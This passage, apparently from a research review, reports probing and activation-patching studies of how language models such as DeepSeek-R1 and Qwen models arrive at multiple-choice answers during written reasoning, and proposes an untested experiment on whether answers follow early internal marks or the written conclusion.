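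In another example, about Python, the probe first predicted the answer for Python 2, then switched when the model wrote that the question was about Python 3. Over many MMLU-Redux questions, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered or backtracked about twice as often when the probe wasn't consistently confident. But these steps didn't reliably come just before or just after a change in the probe's prediction.

A model can also settle on the wrong option during its written reasoning. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) scores every option at five points in the reasoning of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images. In about a third of the model's errors, the wrong option had taken the lead by the midpoint and kept it. In the paper's plotted scores, the right option starts slightly ahead and falls behind within the first quarter of the text. The losing options evidently have usable scores, though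 the model may compute them only when the researchers ask for them.

Naming a candidate in the written reasoning may do little to make a model choose it. Just before Qwen3.5-4B named one candidate, Han and colleagues replaced its activations with those from just before it named another. The model then named the second candidate in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% without the swap. This was an exploratory test on their synthetic puzzles, and the model could correct itself in the text that followed.

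Because of the causal mask, the vectors at the options can't change while the model writes, so any correctness marks there stay as they were before the reasoning began. If the network changes its assessment, it has to record the change at later tokens. The final position can then read both the old marks and the written conclusion. A more direct test, which no one seems to have tried, would be to move the marks to a different option, keep every word of the reasoning fixed, and see whether the letter follows the marks or the written conclusion. Researchers would have to run this test separately on reasoning that names the letter, reasoning that gives only the option's content, and reasoning that stops short of a conclusion.
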